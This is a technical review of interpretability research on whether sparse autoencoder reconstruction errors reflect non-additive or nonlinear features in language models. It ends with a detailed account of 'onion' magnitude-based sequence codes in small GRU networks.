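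They then looked for inputs whose activations would fall in the gaps between weekdays on the ring. Prompts such as "It was {time} on {day}" shifted the activation slightly towards the previous day for early hours and the next day for late ones, as Engels, Michaud and colleagues had reported. But the shift was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. The model stored the time of day almost entirely outside the plane of the ring. With a 6.3-degree shift, a latent that pointed exactly at its weekday would miss about 1.2% of the squared radius.

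Prompts that expressed uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", didn't fill the gaps either. The activation mostly kept the direction of one day and became shorter, by 21 to 27% at an even split. A latent can represent a shorter vector without error by being less active.

If these results hold generally, seven latents are enough to represent the days of the week with very little error. Seven isolated points would not be irreducible in the strict sense, because any two of them lie on a line and so form a part with fewer dimensions. But weekdays are discrete, and the researchers say continuous concepts such as colour may behave differently.

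Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* how such a circle can arise from features that are all one-dimensional. They trained a small autoencoder to compress records of which of 10,000 common words appeared in a stretch of Wikipedia text. Each word had its own direction, and the compressed vector was the sum of the directions of the words present, so the code was additive by construction. The directions for the twelve months still formed a circle in calendar order.

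The circle arose from correlations between words, since neighbouring months tend to occur in the same texts. The same analysis also gave a circle when applied directly to the word data, without any network. The overlap between directions helped the autoencoder, because a text that mentions December probably also mentions Christmas, and the December direction can help reconstruct both words. The circle appeared most readily when the autoencoder had few dimensions or when training penalised large weights.

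An SAE with twelve latents in the right directions could represent this code exactly if its encoder also found the right values, so a circle alone is not evidence of an irreducible feature. The experiment shows that correlations can produce a circle, but not that they produced the circles in GPT-2 or Mistral.

### Do features add when they occur together?

All the curved features so far could belong to an additive code, in which each feature contributes a vector from its own curve. Testing additivity directly requires changing two features separately and together, then comparing the activations. Gupta and colleagues did something close to this, though they did not present it as a test of additivity.

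The researchers took thousands of 16-token web excerpts that ended in a weekday and replaced the day with each of the other six. If the contributions of context and weekday add, a change of context moves all seven activations by the same vector. In the plane of the ring, activations for the same day initially had a typical scatter of 0.65 ring radii. After the researchers subtracted each context's average over the seven days, the scatter fell to 0.23. Roughly seven eighths of the squared scatter therefore came from the shared shift that additivity predicts.

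The remaining scatter, about 5% of the ring's squared radius, is a measured departure from additivity. It need not cause that much reconstruction error, because part of it comes from contexts that enlarge or shrink the whole ring, and an SAE can represent this by making the day's latent more or less active. The measurement covers only two of the model's 4,096 dimensions, and Gupta and colleagues did not run an SAE on these activations.

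The other experiment of this kind measured the model's output. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, used texts that were formal or informal and emotional or neutral, and added a module to an SAE to capture combinations of its latents. Changing one unit of this module affected the model's preference for certain words, and this effect was not the sum of a formality effect and an emotion effect (p = 0.027). But Claflin had picked the unit out of 7,500 for its sensitivity to these texts, which makes a p-value of this size less convincing. The output also comes after many more nonlinear layers, which can turn additive activations into non-additive outputs.

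### Decoders that multiply latents

If interactions between features cause reconstruction error, a decoder that can multiply latents should reduce that error. But a reduction would not prove that the network's features interact, because such a decoder can also correct an SAE's mistakes on an additive code.

In the earlier example with three directions at 120 degrees, the SAE reconstructed only half of the activation when two features were present, because each latent had a value of 0.5 instead of 1. Now add a term to the decoder for features 1 and 2:

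$$2\,z_1 z_2\,(a_1 + a_2)$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the latents' values. With both at 0.5, the term contributes exactly the missing half. With only one feature present, the product is zero and nothing changes. With similar terms for the other two pairs, the FVU falls from 12.5% to zero, although the network only added the features.

In a bilinear autoencoder, each latent is a quadratic function of the activation. A single latent can compute $x_1^2 + x_2^2$, which has the same value everywhere on a circle, so it can detect the whole circle. But Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, train these autoencoders to reconstruct products of the activation's entries rather than the entries themselves. The products are the same for $x$ and $-x$, so a score on them cannot be converted into an FVU. The paper calls direct comparison with SAEs "subtle" and does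 not report how ordinary reconstruction error changes. A later paper, *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026), proposes a "quadratic representation hypothesis" as an alternative to the LRH and treats it as an empirical question whether activations satisfy it.

Claflin's module is meant to reduce ordinary reconstruction error. It takes the SAE's latents as input and adds a linear term and a term made of products of pairs of latents. Training it together with a 50,000-latent SAE on the language model OpenLLaMA-3B reduced the error by 41%, from 0.275 to 0.162. However, the module makes up about 32% of all the parameters, so the comparison does not match parameter counts. The 41% reduction also combines the effects of the linear and product terms.

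A second version separates them better. Claflin first trained the SAE alone, then trained the module to predict the SAE's error. The module's correction reduced that error by 23%. The linear term accounted for 95.5% of the correction, so the products removed about 1% of the original error. The 23% is also hard to interpret because the comparison kept only the SAE's 250 strongest latents, which raised its error from 0.136 to 0.367. The linear term may largely have restored what this restriction removed.

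The closest to a matched comparison is Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*. They kept the standard encoder and gave the decoder terms for pairs and triples of latents:

$$\hat x = b + \sum_i z_i a_i + \lambda_2 \sum_{i,j} z_i z_j\, b_{ij} + \lambda_3 \sum_{i,j,k} z_i z_j z_k\, c_{ijk}$$

The vectors $b_{ij}$ and $c_{ijk}$ are not free parameters, since there would be far too many of them. The decoder builds them from 64 or 128 shared components. This adds about 3% to the number of parameters on GPT-2 and, by the paper's formula, about 8% on Gemma 2 2B. All the SAEs had 16,384 latents, with 64 active. The researchers used TopK, BatchTopK (which shares the budget of active latents across a batch of tokens) and Matryoshka SAEs (which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones). The mean squared errors were, without and with the extra terms:

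| Model | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.52 → 0.55 | 0.53 → 0.54 | 0.60 → 0.58 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.03 → 0.04 | 0.03 → 0.04 | 0.04 → 0.04 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.23 → 0.23 | 0.22 → 0.23 | 0.24 → 0.23 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.59 → 1.65 | 1.58 → 1.68 | 1.69 → 1.64 |

The error rose in seven of the twelve comparisons, fell in three and stayed the same in two. A PolySAE with $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ set to zero is an ordinary SAE, so the best possible PolySAE is at least as good as the best possible SAE, and the increases must come from training. But if interactions made up a large and easily learned part of the error, we would expect a clear decrease. On GPT-2, increasing the number of shared components beyond 64 did not reduce the error either.

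Koromilas and colleagues still find the extra terms useful. Single latents became better at identifying topics and languages, and many of the learned pairs make sense, such as "star" and "coffee" in texts about Starbucks. A language model rated 70,000 pairs, and 12% scored above 0.9 out of 1 for matching the combined concept. These results may be better evidence about how to describe an activation than about what an SAE misses, because an ordinary SAE can give Starbucks its own latent and leave no error.

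The researchers do not measure how much any of these pairs contributes to an ordinary SAE's error. No other study seems to have traced a measured share of the error to a specific non-additive feature.

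## Does the network use what the error contains?

A large SAE error would mean little if the network did not use what the SAE leaves out. Noise in directions that no later layer uses raises the FVU as much as a missing feature does. To test whether the network uses what the error contains, researchers change an activation while the model runs and measure how the model's predictions change.

### Gurnee's comparison with random changes

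Wes Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, replaced activations in GPT-2 small with their SAE reconstructions, and compared the damage with that of random changes of the same length. The measure was the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after the change,

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\ln\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

where $P(t)$ is the probability that the model normally gives to $t$ as the next token, and $Q(t)$ is the probability after the change. Over 2 million tokens, the reconstructions caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much divergence as the random changes, depending on the layer.

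Gurnee found that shortening the true activation to the reconstruction's length had almost no effect, so shrinkage did not cause the gap. The gap also stayed above a factor of two when Gurnee changed a single token, so it did not come only from errors that build up across tokens. Its size varied a lot between reconstructions. Many did about as much damage as a typical random change, and many others did far more.

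Gurnee's possible causes included features that are "fundamentally nonlinear", but also that random changes are a bad comparison. Suppose activations have 1,000 dimensions and 500 of them have little effect on the model's output. Half of a random change's squared length then lies in those 500 dimensions. For small changes, the divergence grows with the square of the length, so an error of the same length that lies entirely in the other 500 dimensions causes twice the divergence. By the same arithmetic, GPT-2 small would show a gap of 2.2 if it responded to about 350 of its 768 dimensions, and 4.5 if it responded to about 170.

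A commenter on Gurnee's post suggested that the gap might be a good sign for SAEs. A random vector of length 1 in 768 dimensions changes the reading along any one direction by only about 0.04, and changes that small may have little effect on later layers. If an SAE has the right directions but computes slightly wrong values, its error is concentrated on a few features and has a larger effect. Gurnee replied that, if so, every reconstruction should do unusual damage, but many did not.

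### Fairer comparisons

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) moved an activation towards another real activation, and separately towards a random vector drawn with the mean and covariance of real activations. The model's output changed after a shorter step towards the real activation, which suggested that real features have more effect than arbitrary directions. They did not test SAE errors, but their work led to a better comparison.

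Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in this design. Moving a fraction $t$ of the way from $x$ to another activation $y$ gives

$$x + t(y - x) = (1-t)\,x + t\,y$$

so the step also weakens everything that $x$ represents. An SAE's error need not do this. They therefore took the difference between two other activations and added it to $x$. Steps that partly removed $x$ had a larger effect than these, and Heimersheim has since added a note to the earlier post expressing less confidence in its result.

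Each comparison controls for something different:

| Change to the activation | What it matches in the SAE's error | What it leaves uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | Length | Whether the change lies where activations vary |
| Step towards another real activation | Length, and roughly the directions in which activations vary | The step also removes part of the current activation |
| Difference between two random vectors with the covariance of real activations | Length and roughly those directions, without the removal | Any structure beyond covariance |
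| Difference between two other real activations | The same, plus combinations of features that really occur | Whether the change concerns features relevant to this token |

When Lee and Heimersheim repeated Gurnee's experiment with the last two comparisons, most of the gap closed. At layer 6, SAE errors did nearly the same damage as differences between random vectors with the right covariance. Results at other layers varied considerably, and they say questions remain about those layers. Engels and colleagues later wrote that the effect "disappears", which overstates this result.

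The two kinds of difference had almost the same effect, so covariance seems to explain most of what Gurnee saw. SAE errors lie largely in directions where activations vary, and the model responds to those directions, which rules out the error being mostly inert noise. But if features are directions, the difference between two activations is a sum of feature directions with positive and negative weights, so an SAE error that does about as much damage as such a difference is not evidence of anything nonlinear.

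One related result suggests that a set of SAE latents leaves something out. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations by combining latents. Choosing latents to match the statistics and geometry of real activations made the artificial ones behave more realistically, but they still lacked the plateaus around real activations, which are regions where the model's output barely changes. What is missing could be in the reconstruction error, but it could also be a rule about which latents occur together and how strongly, which is compatible with an additive code.

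### Adding back each part of the error

Engels and colleagues asked whether the linear and nonlinear parts of the error both matter. They used the SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B that had an L0 of about 60 or a width of about 16,000. For each, they gave the model the reconstruction plus one part of the error and measured how much of the lost performance returned:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{\text{loss with } \mathrm{SAE}(x)\; -\; \text{loss with } \mathrm{SAE}(x) + \text{part}}{\text{loss with } \mathrm{SAE}(x)\; -\; \text{loss with } x}$$

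Both parts of the error recovered loss roughly in proportion to their size, with the linear part perhaps recovering slightly more than expected. This comparison is loose because the researchers measured size both by length and by share of variance, which can give different proportions. For example, if the two parts are perpendicular and equally long, each has half of the error's squared length but 71% of its length.

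The result shows that the model is about equally sensitive to both parts of the error. It does not show what either part consists of, because adding back any piece of the error brings the activation closer to its true value. If the extra loss grows with the squared length of the remaining error, splitting the error at random into two uncorrelated halves should give the same proportional recovery.

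The definitions of the two parts make the limitation clearer. The reconstruction plus the nonlinear error equals the activation minus the linear error:

$$\mathrm{SAE}(x) + \text{nonlinear error} = x - (Bx + b_0)$$

In this half of the test, the model therefore receives a linear function of its own activation. The remaining loss measures how much that linear distortion harms performance, whether the activation contains directions, circles or onion representations.

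In the other half, the model receives its activation minus the nonlinear error. If that error consists of the SAE's own mistakes, the experiment inserts those mistakes into a model that normally never encounters them. The model may then perform worse even if it uses nothing in the nonlinear error. So a replacement test measures sensitivity to the error. To find out whether the error contains information that the model uses, researchers have to compare errors on different inputs.

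### Error nodes in circuits

Circuit studies allow such comparisons. A circuit is a graph of the components that produce a particular behaviour, and Samuel Marks and colleagues, in their work on sparse feature circuits, built such graphs from SAE latents. They kept the reconstruction error at each site as an extra node, so that the graph still contained everything the model computed. A circuit's faithfulness is

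$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ measures performance on the task, $C$ is the circuit, $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every node replaced by its average value. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone does as well as the model.

Shi and colleagues report that roughly 100 nodes explained most of the small model Pythia-70M's behaviour when choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, whereas about 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half of it. The circuits that Marks and colleagues interpreted were smaller and had a faithfulness of only 0.21. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupted the model, and did more harm than removing those in the attention and MLP sublayers.

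This difference has a simple explanation, which Gurnee gave for a similar pattern in GPT-2. Replacing the residual stream replaces everything earlier layers contributed, whereas replacing one sublayer's output leaves the other contributions intact. In Gurnee's experiments, SAEs for attention outputs caused only 0.9 to 1.7 times as much divergence as random changes.

The LessWrong post *What is the functional role of SAE errors* describes a replication on Gemma 2 2B, using sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate", after which the model should prefer "go" to "goes". Removing the residual-stream error nodes was again much more destructive. The replication also found a problem with average faithfulness. When the full model barely prefers the right verb, the score's denominator is close to zero, so the score can be extreme. The faithfulness of a circuit of about 1,000 nodes was 0.83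 on all 50,538 examples but 0.53 on the 16,433 where the model was confident. The circuit worked well on about half of those 16,433 and failed almost completely on the rest.

In the comments, a reader suggested that the error nodes might matter only because removing them gives later layers an input unlike any they normally receive. One of the researchers answered that the error nodes seemed to contain information about the particular sentence. Replacing their values in the original run with those from a sentence that calls for the other verb form made the model favour that form. The reader agreed that this weakened the objection, though both explanations could be partly right.

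This is better evidence than a rise in loss that the network uses the error, but it could occur even if the SAE had missed no feature. If an SAE always reconstructs its plural-subject feature 10% too weakly, the remaining 10% is in the error, and moving the error from a plural sentence to a singular one makes a plural verb more likely. The reader proposed repeating the analysis separately for linear and nonlinear error. No published circuit study appears to have done so.

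### What a replacement score counts

*Circuit Tracing*, the 2025 Anthropic report, used transcoders instead of SAEs. A transcoder uses sparse latents to predict an MLP sublayer's output from its input. A per-layer transcoder does this for one sublayer, while a cross-layer transcoder's latents can also contribute to the outputs of later sublayers. Error nodes add the difference between the predicted and actual outputs, so the graph reproduces the model exactly on a given prompt.

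The replacement score is the share of influence, over all paths from the input to the output, that goes through latents without passing through an error node. According to Shi and colleagues, it was 0.61 for a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million latents and 0.37 for per-layer transcoders of the same total size. A second score, completeness, counts individual links instead of whole paths, and it was only slightly higher for the cross-layer transcoder, at 0.80 compared with 0.78.

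Path length explains most of the difference between the two scores. A path avoids the error nodes only if every link in it does, so if each link avoids them at the rate given by the completeness score, the replacement score should be about that rate raised to the power of the path length:

| Transcoder | Completeness | Average path length | Completeness to the power of path length | Measured replacement score |
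|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 3.7 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 2.3 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The estimates are close to the measured scores. Shortening the paths to 2.3 while holding completeness at 0.78 would alone raise the estimate from 0.40 to 0.56. Most of the improvement therefore reflects shorter paths, and is little evidence of whether the errors themselves became smaller.

For the same reason, the 39% of path influence that runs through error nodes can't be compared with an FVU of 22% or 31%. FVU is measured at one layer and doesn't depend on the number of steps in a path. It also weights each direction by its variance, while a path score weights it by its effect on the output. Suppose an activation has two parts, with variances of 99 and 1, and the output multiplies the first by 0.1 and the second by 10, so they typically contribute about 1 and 10 to the output. An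 SAE that misses only the second part has an FVU of 1%, yet about 91% of the influence runs through its error. Finally, a transcoder's error is in the output of an MLP, so it is a different quantity from $x - \mathrm{SAE}(x)$.

### When variance and effect come apart

In real models too, a direction's variance can be a poor guide to its effect. Shi and colleagues describe a case in which replacing the value along the highest-variance direction with its value from another input had no functional effect after the first token. An ordinary SAE used 593 latents for this direction, while an end-to-end SAE, which is trained to preserve the model's predictions, used two. An SAE that reconstructed the direction badly would have a high FVU but would barely affect the model's predictions.

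Lee and Heimersheim saw the same separation in the errors of end-to-end SAEs, which are generally large but change the model's predictions little. When they scaled the errors to different lengths, the effect on predictions stayed small up to a length of about 50, or about 60% of the average distance between two activations at that layer, and then rose sharply.

The fraction of variance explained can also improve while the predictions get worse. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a personal research log, reports this pattern in middle layers as models grow, with sparsity held fixed. It attributes the pattern to the activations' variance growing with the model. If the squared error doubles from 10 to 20 while the variance rises from 100 to 400, the variance explained goes up from 90% to 95%.

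The most detailed recent case is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, 2026), which uses a method called the Jacobian lens. For each token (a word or word piece) in the model's vocabulary, the lens finds a direction in the activations that, on average across many contexts, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. Gurnee and colleagues took vectors representing concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and split each into a combination of 16 lens directions and a remainder. The combination held a median of only 6 to 7% of the concept vector's variance.

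They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it, and tried to swap its choice for another. Swapping the small component put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. When the researchers also prevented the remainder from changing the lens directions in later layers, its effect fell to zero.

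Two features of the design limit what we can infer about variance from these percentages. First, the researchers rescaled every change to the same magnitude, whereas in a real concept vector the remainder is almost four times as long as the small component. In a related experiment, however, the remainder had little effect even at several times the strength. Second, the task favours the lens directions, which the method selects for their influence on the model's output. The model could still write fluently and parse its input when the researchers suppressed the small component, so other parts of the activation must also contribute substantially to its computation.

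Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, explain why so little variance can have such an effect. The lens favours directions along which a small change grows through later layers, persists across tokens and acts similarly in different contexts. All three properties depend on how the network processes a change, not on how much activations vary along the direction. They prove that a direction the lens selects can explain an arbitrarily small or large share of the variance.

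An SAE could therefore have a low FVU and still miss a component that the model relies on for some tasks. The Jacobian-lens study compared the lens with individual SAE directions, but Shi and colleagues point out that this does not test whether an SAE's reconstruction preserves the lens component of an activation. If a reconstruction loses that component, the missing part would be a sum of directions, which a better dictionary could represent.

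## How can a recurrent network store a sequence by magnitude?

The best-documented candidate for a feature that is not a direction comes from networks much smaller than a language model. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained networks to memorise and repeat short sequences. They concluded that the smallest networks use an onion representation, which marks a token's position by the size of its vector. Their evidence comes from editing a network's memory and checking whether its output changes as predicted, not from SAEs.

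### The repeat task

A recurrent network reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps all its memory of the sequence in a single vector, the hidden state $h_t$, which it updates at every step. In the repeat task, the network reads between one and nine random tokens drawn from 30 symbols, then a special token that signals it to start, and must output the sequence in the same order. The state after the last token of the sequence, $h_L$, is a bottleneck because the network no longer has access to the tokens. During output, the network receives each token it has just produced as its next input, and the onion code depends on this feedback.

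Csordás and colleagues used gated recurrent units (GRUs), whose update rule is

$$z_t = \sigma(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1} + b_z), \qquad r_t = \sigma(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1} + b_r)$$

$$u_t = \tanh\big(W_h x_t + U_h (r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + b_h\big), \qquad h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot u_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the vector for the current token, $\sigma$ maps every entry to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The candidate $u_t$ is the new content, and the gate $z_t$ sets how much of it enters the state. Where an entry of the gate is 1, the new content fully replaces the old, and where it is 0, the old content stays. The researchers chose GRUs over the more common LSTMs because an LSTM has two state vectors, which makes its memory harder to edit.

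They trained five networks at each of six hidden sizes, from 48 to 1,024 entries, on a million random sequences, then tested them on 5,000 sequences outside the training data. Networks of size 48 repeated 95% of the test sequences without a mistake, those of size 64 repeated 97%, and larger ones repeated essentially all of them. Memorising the training data cannot explain these scores, since there are about 20 trillion possible sequences of length nine alone.

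### A subspace for each position

The first hypothesis, following the LRH, was that a network stores each position's token in its own linear subspace of $h_L$. If so, replacing the contents of one subspace should change only one token of the output.

An interchange intervention tests this by moving part of one run's state into another. Suppose the network reads the base sequence (k, d, m, c) in one run and the source sequence (b, q, a, r) in another. If we copy the subspaces for positions 1 and 3 from the source state into the base state, the intervention succeeds only if the network outputs (b, d, a, c).

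The subspaces need not line up with individual entries of the state, so the researchers had to search for them. They used a variant of distributed alignment search, which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced to replace brute-force searches through hand-picked alignments. The method learns a rotation matrix $R$. In the rotated coordinates, a list of zeros and ones, $A_k$, marks those that belong to position $k$, and the edited state is

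$$\hat h = R^\top\big(A_k \odot R\,h^{\text{source}} + (1 - A_k) \odot R\,h^{\text{base}}\big)$$

The search keeps the trained network frozen and adjusts only $R$ and the lists, so that the network produces the predicted sequence as often as possible. In the original method, a researcher has to choose the size of each subspace by hand. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) removed that step, and the variant for the GRUs also learns the sizes. This could matter because every sequence has a first token but only one in nine has a ninth, so a network might use more coordinates for the first position. Each coordinate belongs to at most one position, and some can belong to none.

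The search found position subspaces that worked in networks of size 512 and 1,024. It failed almost completely at sizes 48, 64 and 128.

### Pairs of neighbouring tokens

The second hypothesis was that the networks store overlapping pairs, or bigrams. For the sequence (b, d, a, c), the pairs are (b, d), (d, a) and (a, c). With feedback, a network that has just produced d can retrieve the pair that starts with d and output a. This method fails when tokens repeat. In (a, c, c, d), two pairs start with c, so the network needs other information to select the right one. The trained GRUs repeat such sequences correctly, so they cannot be using pairs alone.

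Changing one token changes two pairs, so the intervention copies two subspaces, and the source sequence must have the same neighbours around the changed token. The researchers changed only one token at a time because changing several would replace most of the state and make the test too easy. Pairs explained the networks of size 256 well and those of size 128 partly, but again failed to explain those of sizes 48 and 64.

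A network with a separate subspace for every position would also pass the test for pairs, because the intervention on pairs changes everything that the intervention on single positions does. The smallest networks fail the test for pairs, which is further evidence that they have no separate subspaces for positions.

### Gates that close together

After ruling out both hypotheses for the smallest networks, Csordás and colleagues looked at the gates $z_t$. In a network of size 1,024, the gates close sharply and at different times. The gates for one group of channels (entries of the state) close after the first token, those for another group after the second, and so on. In a network of size 64, all the gates close gradually and together as the sequence goes on.

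Unrolling the update rule shows what each pattern does to the memory. For a single channel, starting from an empty state,

$$h_L = \sum_{j=1}^{L} w_j\,u_j, \qquad w_j = z_j \prod_{t=j+1}^{L} (1 - z_t)$$

The weight $w_j$ is the share of token $j$'s content that survives to the end. Four tokens give, for example:

| Gate at steps 1 to 4 | Weight of tokens 1 to 4 in the final state |
|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
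| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 0.286, 0.103, 0.039 | 0.62, 0.25, 0.10, 0.04 |

A channel that closes sharply keeps only the last token it let in. If different channels close at different steps, each position gets its own subspace, as in the large networks. A channel that closes gradually keeps all four tokens, and in this example each token's weight is 0.4 times the previous token's. If every channel closes gradually, the state is a sum in which earlier tokens have larger weights. The calculation assumes that the content $u_j$ depends only on token $j$, but in a real GRU it also depends on the previous state.

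This pattern suggested the third hypothesis, that a token has the same direction wherever it occurs and its magnitude gives its position. The network first outputs the token with the largest magnitude. When it receives that token back as input, the network subtracts the token from the state, which leaves the second token as the largest, and so on. The study does not trace this subtraction through the GRU's weights.

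### The onion intervention

To test the idea, the researchers edited a single token at position $j$ by adding a scaled difference to the state:

$$h' = h + s_j \odot \big(E[\text{new}] - E[\text{old}]\big), \qquad s_j = g\,\gamma^{\,j} + \beta\, j + b$$

$E$ is a table with one vector for each of the 30 symbols, which the researchers trained from scratch for the intervention. The scale $s_j$ depends only on the position $j$, mainly through the exponential $\gamma^{\,j}$. The parameters $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $b$ each have a separate value for every channel. If the hypothesis is right, the network should output the original sequence with only token $j$ changed.

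These are the results of all three interventions, averaged over five networks per size:

| Hidden size | Unigram subspaces | Bigram subspaces | Onion intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

At size 64, the unedited network is right on 97% of sequences, so a score of 87% is only 10 percentage points below the ceiling. The unigram test is stricter than the onion test because it replaces about half of the tokens at once, while the onion test replaces one. But the bigram test also replaces only one, and it scores 1%.

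As a control, the researchers fixed $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, and accuracy at size 64 fell from 87% to 21%. With the formula as printed, the scale becomes $j$ plus a learned constant. The vectors in $E$ can absorb any overall factor, so the control can still fit a scale that decreases linearly from the first position to the last, but it cannot fit an exponential. The drop in accuracy is therefore evidence for exponential decay in particular, not just for some dependence on position.

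Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, researchers can match any network to any algorithm if they may use arbitrarily complex maps between the two. The onion intervention learns its own vectors, but it is far more restricted than such maps because it can only add a fixed vector for each combination of old token, new token and position. At size 64 it has 2,176 parameters, fewer than the roughly 2,700 free parameters of the subspace search.

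Csordás and colleagues show that adding the scaled difference is equivalent to an interchange intervention, even though it uses nothing from a second run. If we decode a state into its tokens, swap in the token that another sequence has at position $j$, and add the scaled vectors up again, we get the same result.

The separate parameters for each channel weaken the test, because they allow a token's direction to depend on its position, contrary to the hypothesis. Suppose a token's vector has two equal entries, and the scale is multiplied by 0.4 per position in the first channel and by 0.8 in the second. The token contributes $(1, 1)$ at position 1 and $(0.16, 0.64)$ at position 3, which points 31 degrees away. The gates of the small networks close roughly in step, which suggests that the scales are similar across channels, but the study does not report how similar the fitted scales are. An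 intervention with one shared scale for all channels would have been a cleaner test.

### A toy model with one scale

The researchers also built a model that has a single scale by design. Its state is a vector plus one number, the current scale $s_t$, and each token enters the vector multiplied by that number:

$$h_{t+1} = h_t + s_t\,x_t$$

The scale is 1 for the first token and is multiplied by $\gamma = 0.4$ for each later one. When the output begins, the scale restarts at $-1$ and shrinks in the same way, so each token the model outputs is fed back and subtracted at the same strength it was added. The researchers trained only the token vectors and the output layer. All five copies they trained repeated every test sequence correctly.

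Take the sequence (a, c, c, d). The tokens enter with scales 1, 0.4, 0.16 and 0.064, and the two copies of c add up, so the final state is

$$a + 0.4\,c + 0.16\,c + 0.064\,d \;=\; a + 0.56\,c + 0.064\,d$$

Decoding then goes as follows:

| Step | State | Largest token (output) | Amount subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a + 0.56c + 0.064d | a | 1 × a |
| 2 | 0.56c + 0.064d | c | 0.4 × c |
| 3 | 0.16c + 0.064d | c | 0.16 × c |
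| 4 | 0.064d | d | 0.064 × d |

The two copies of c lie on the same line, and no direction in the state is specific to position 2 or position 3. The model can still tell the copies apart because, after it subtracts the first copy at its known strength, what remains of c is larger than d.

This works for every sequence as long as each token outweighs everything that comes after it. The worst case is a sequence such as (a, c, c, c), in which all the later tokens are the same and their scales add up. For a token with a scale of 1, the later scales sum to at most

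$$\gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1 - \gamma}$$

which is less than 1 exactly when $\gamma < 0.5$. With $\gamma = 0.4$, the three copies of c add up to 0.624 and a still comes first. With $\gamma = 0.6$ they add up to 1.176, and the model would wrongly output c. The argument assumes token vectors that are perpendicular and equally long, which is possible here because even the smallest GRUs have more than 30 dimensions.

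A small $\gamma$ separates the tokens better but makes the last ones tiny. The ninth token in the toy model has a scale of $0.4^8$, or about 0.0007. In bf16, a 16-bit format that many neural networks use, numbers just above 1 are about 0.008 apart, so a single channel would lose the ninth token. Csordás and colleagues nevertheless found that GRUs learn the code easily in bf16. They suggest that many channels hold redundant copies and work as an ensemble, but they don't know how long a sequence the code could hold.

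### Earlier versions in psychology

Psychologists Page and Norris had proposed a similar mechanism much earlier, in *The primacy model* (1998), to explain how people recall a short list in order. In their model, each item is activated less strongly than the one before it, and people recall the list by repeatedly choosing the most active item and then suppressing it.

*Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items* explains that most models of this kind have one unit for each item, and in their simplest form they cannot represent the same item in two positions. If the strengths for (a, c, c, d) were 4, 3, 2 and 1, c would have a total strength of 5 and be recalled before a. Suppressing c would then remove both copies. The onion code avoids the first problem by making strengths fall exponentially and the second by subtracting only one copy's strength.

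The solution in the larger GRUs has precedents too. *Short-term memory for serial order* (2006) describes a recurrent network that stores a sequence in sustained patterns of activation. A published comment on it, *A fundamental limitation of the conjunctive codes learned in PDP models*, notes that this network codes items and their order jointly, whereas most models of short-term memory use the same code for a letter wherever it occurs. Monkeys' brains may also separate positions. In *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex*, monkeys remembered a sequence of three targets, and activity in the prefrontal cortex split into three nearly perpendicular subspaces, one for each place in the sequence.

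### Probes, with and without feedback

If the smallest GRUs really use an onion code, a decoder that tries to read all the tokens at once should do badly, while one that peels them off in order should do well. Csordás and colleagues trained five probes on the final state $h_L$. A linear probe and an MLP probe each predicted the whole sequence in one pass. Two GRU probes produced it token by token, one with feedback and one without. The onion probe repeatedly classified the largest token and subtracted it:

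$$h_t = h_{t-1} - s_t\,E[y_t]$$

where $y_t$ is the token it has just identified and $s_t$ is a learned scale of the same form as in the intervention.

They also trained a second set of GRUs that received no feedback during output, only a blank token at each step. Without feedback, a network cannot rely on its own output to remove a token from the state. These networks solved the task well at every size except 48. The results at size 64 for both sets were:

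| Test | GRUs trained with feedback | GRUs trained without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1% | 89% |
| MLP probe | 4% | 95% |
| GRU probe without feedback | 25% | 98% |
| GRU probe with feedback | 98% | 100% |
| Onion probe | 97% | 96% |
| Unigram intervention | 0% | 37% |
| Bigram intervention | 1% | 95% |
| Onion intervention | 87% | 41% |

The probe scores presumably measure accuracy on whole sequences, since the first token dominates an onion code and a linear probe should be able to read that token alone.

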